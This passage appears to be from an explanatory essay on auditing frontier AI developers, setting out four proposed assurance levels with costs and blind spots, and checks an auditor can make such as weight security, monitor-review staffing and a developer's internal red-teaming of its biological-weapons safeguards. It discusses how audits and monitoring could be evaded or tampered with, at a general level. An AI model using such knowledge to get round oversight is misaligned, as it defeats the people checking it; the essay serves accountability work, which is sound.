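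It is hard to decide which changes are significant enough to suspend the certificate. If every small update suspends it, the auditor will spend all her time restoring it. If only a new model does, she won't notice when somebody switches off a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. A kosher agency has an easier job because it can require approval for every new ingredient.

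### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which mainly indicate how much an auditor has had to take on trust. Each level requires the access of the one below it, plus more.

| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Prompting several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
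| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, sample training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, training data and major decisions | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered monitoring or hardware |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, inspection of chips and buildings at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

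At the first level, an auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, she could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year.

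The third level wasn't feasible, partly because an auditor would have to track the company's computing power precisely enough to rule out a large secret training run, which is technically hard. At the lower levels, auditors will probably have to take the company's word for how it uses its computing power. Auditors also need a way to examine valuable models without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system for this, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

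There are also organizational obstacles. The third level requires several accredited auditors working over several years, an oversight body that sees their unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the developer. METR's work at Anthropic meets the last condition, but no established body accredits frontier AI auditors.

The fourth level assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Auditors would need records that the company couldn't alter undetected, and they might take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams would check the same company independently, probably with government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. As of early December 2026, no published audit seems to have reached either level.

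Even the top levels would address companies' secrecy more than models' opacity. An auditor at the third level would use interpretability research, but Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the industry's best alignment techniques could remain. Even if the auditor were nearly certain that the company had told her everything it knew about a model, the company itself might not know enough about it.

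### What an auditor can verify without explaining the model

An auditor can still check many of the things a developer promises. She can find out who is able to copy the model's weights, and she can hire people to try to steal them. She can read the records of a release decision and interview the staff who objected. She can compare the model she tested with the one customers are using. If the company refuses to show her something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say she should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as a financial auditor might.

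Staffing is also easy to check. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 2,000 suspicious events a day, and two employees review them at five minutes per event. Together they can review 192 in an eight-hour day, less than a tenth of those flagged. An auditor can tell, without understanding the model, that the company needs more reviewers or better monitors.

An auditor can also check promises with deadlines. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on October 6, after a comparison with the attacks that outsiders had found against its biological weapons safeguards between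 April and September. An auditor could read the comparison, repeat part of it, and ask whether it also covered chemical weapons.

These checks matter because ordinary failures can be dangerous. A thief can copy a model's weights whether or not anyone understands them, and an auditor can trace a company's decision to skip a promised test under commercial pressure. These checks are probably the part of AI auditing most like kosher supervision.

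A developer's records can be as accurate as Procter & Gamble's affidavits without showing that its model is safe, and people may mistake one for the other. An auditor should therefore report what the company did separately from how she expects the model to behave. She can be almost certain that the company ran all 200 of the tests it promised, but she has to judge whether the model will behave well next spring. She should give her reasons for that judgment and the date on which she expects to check again.
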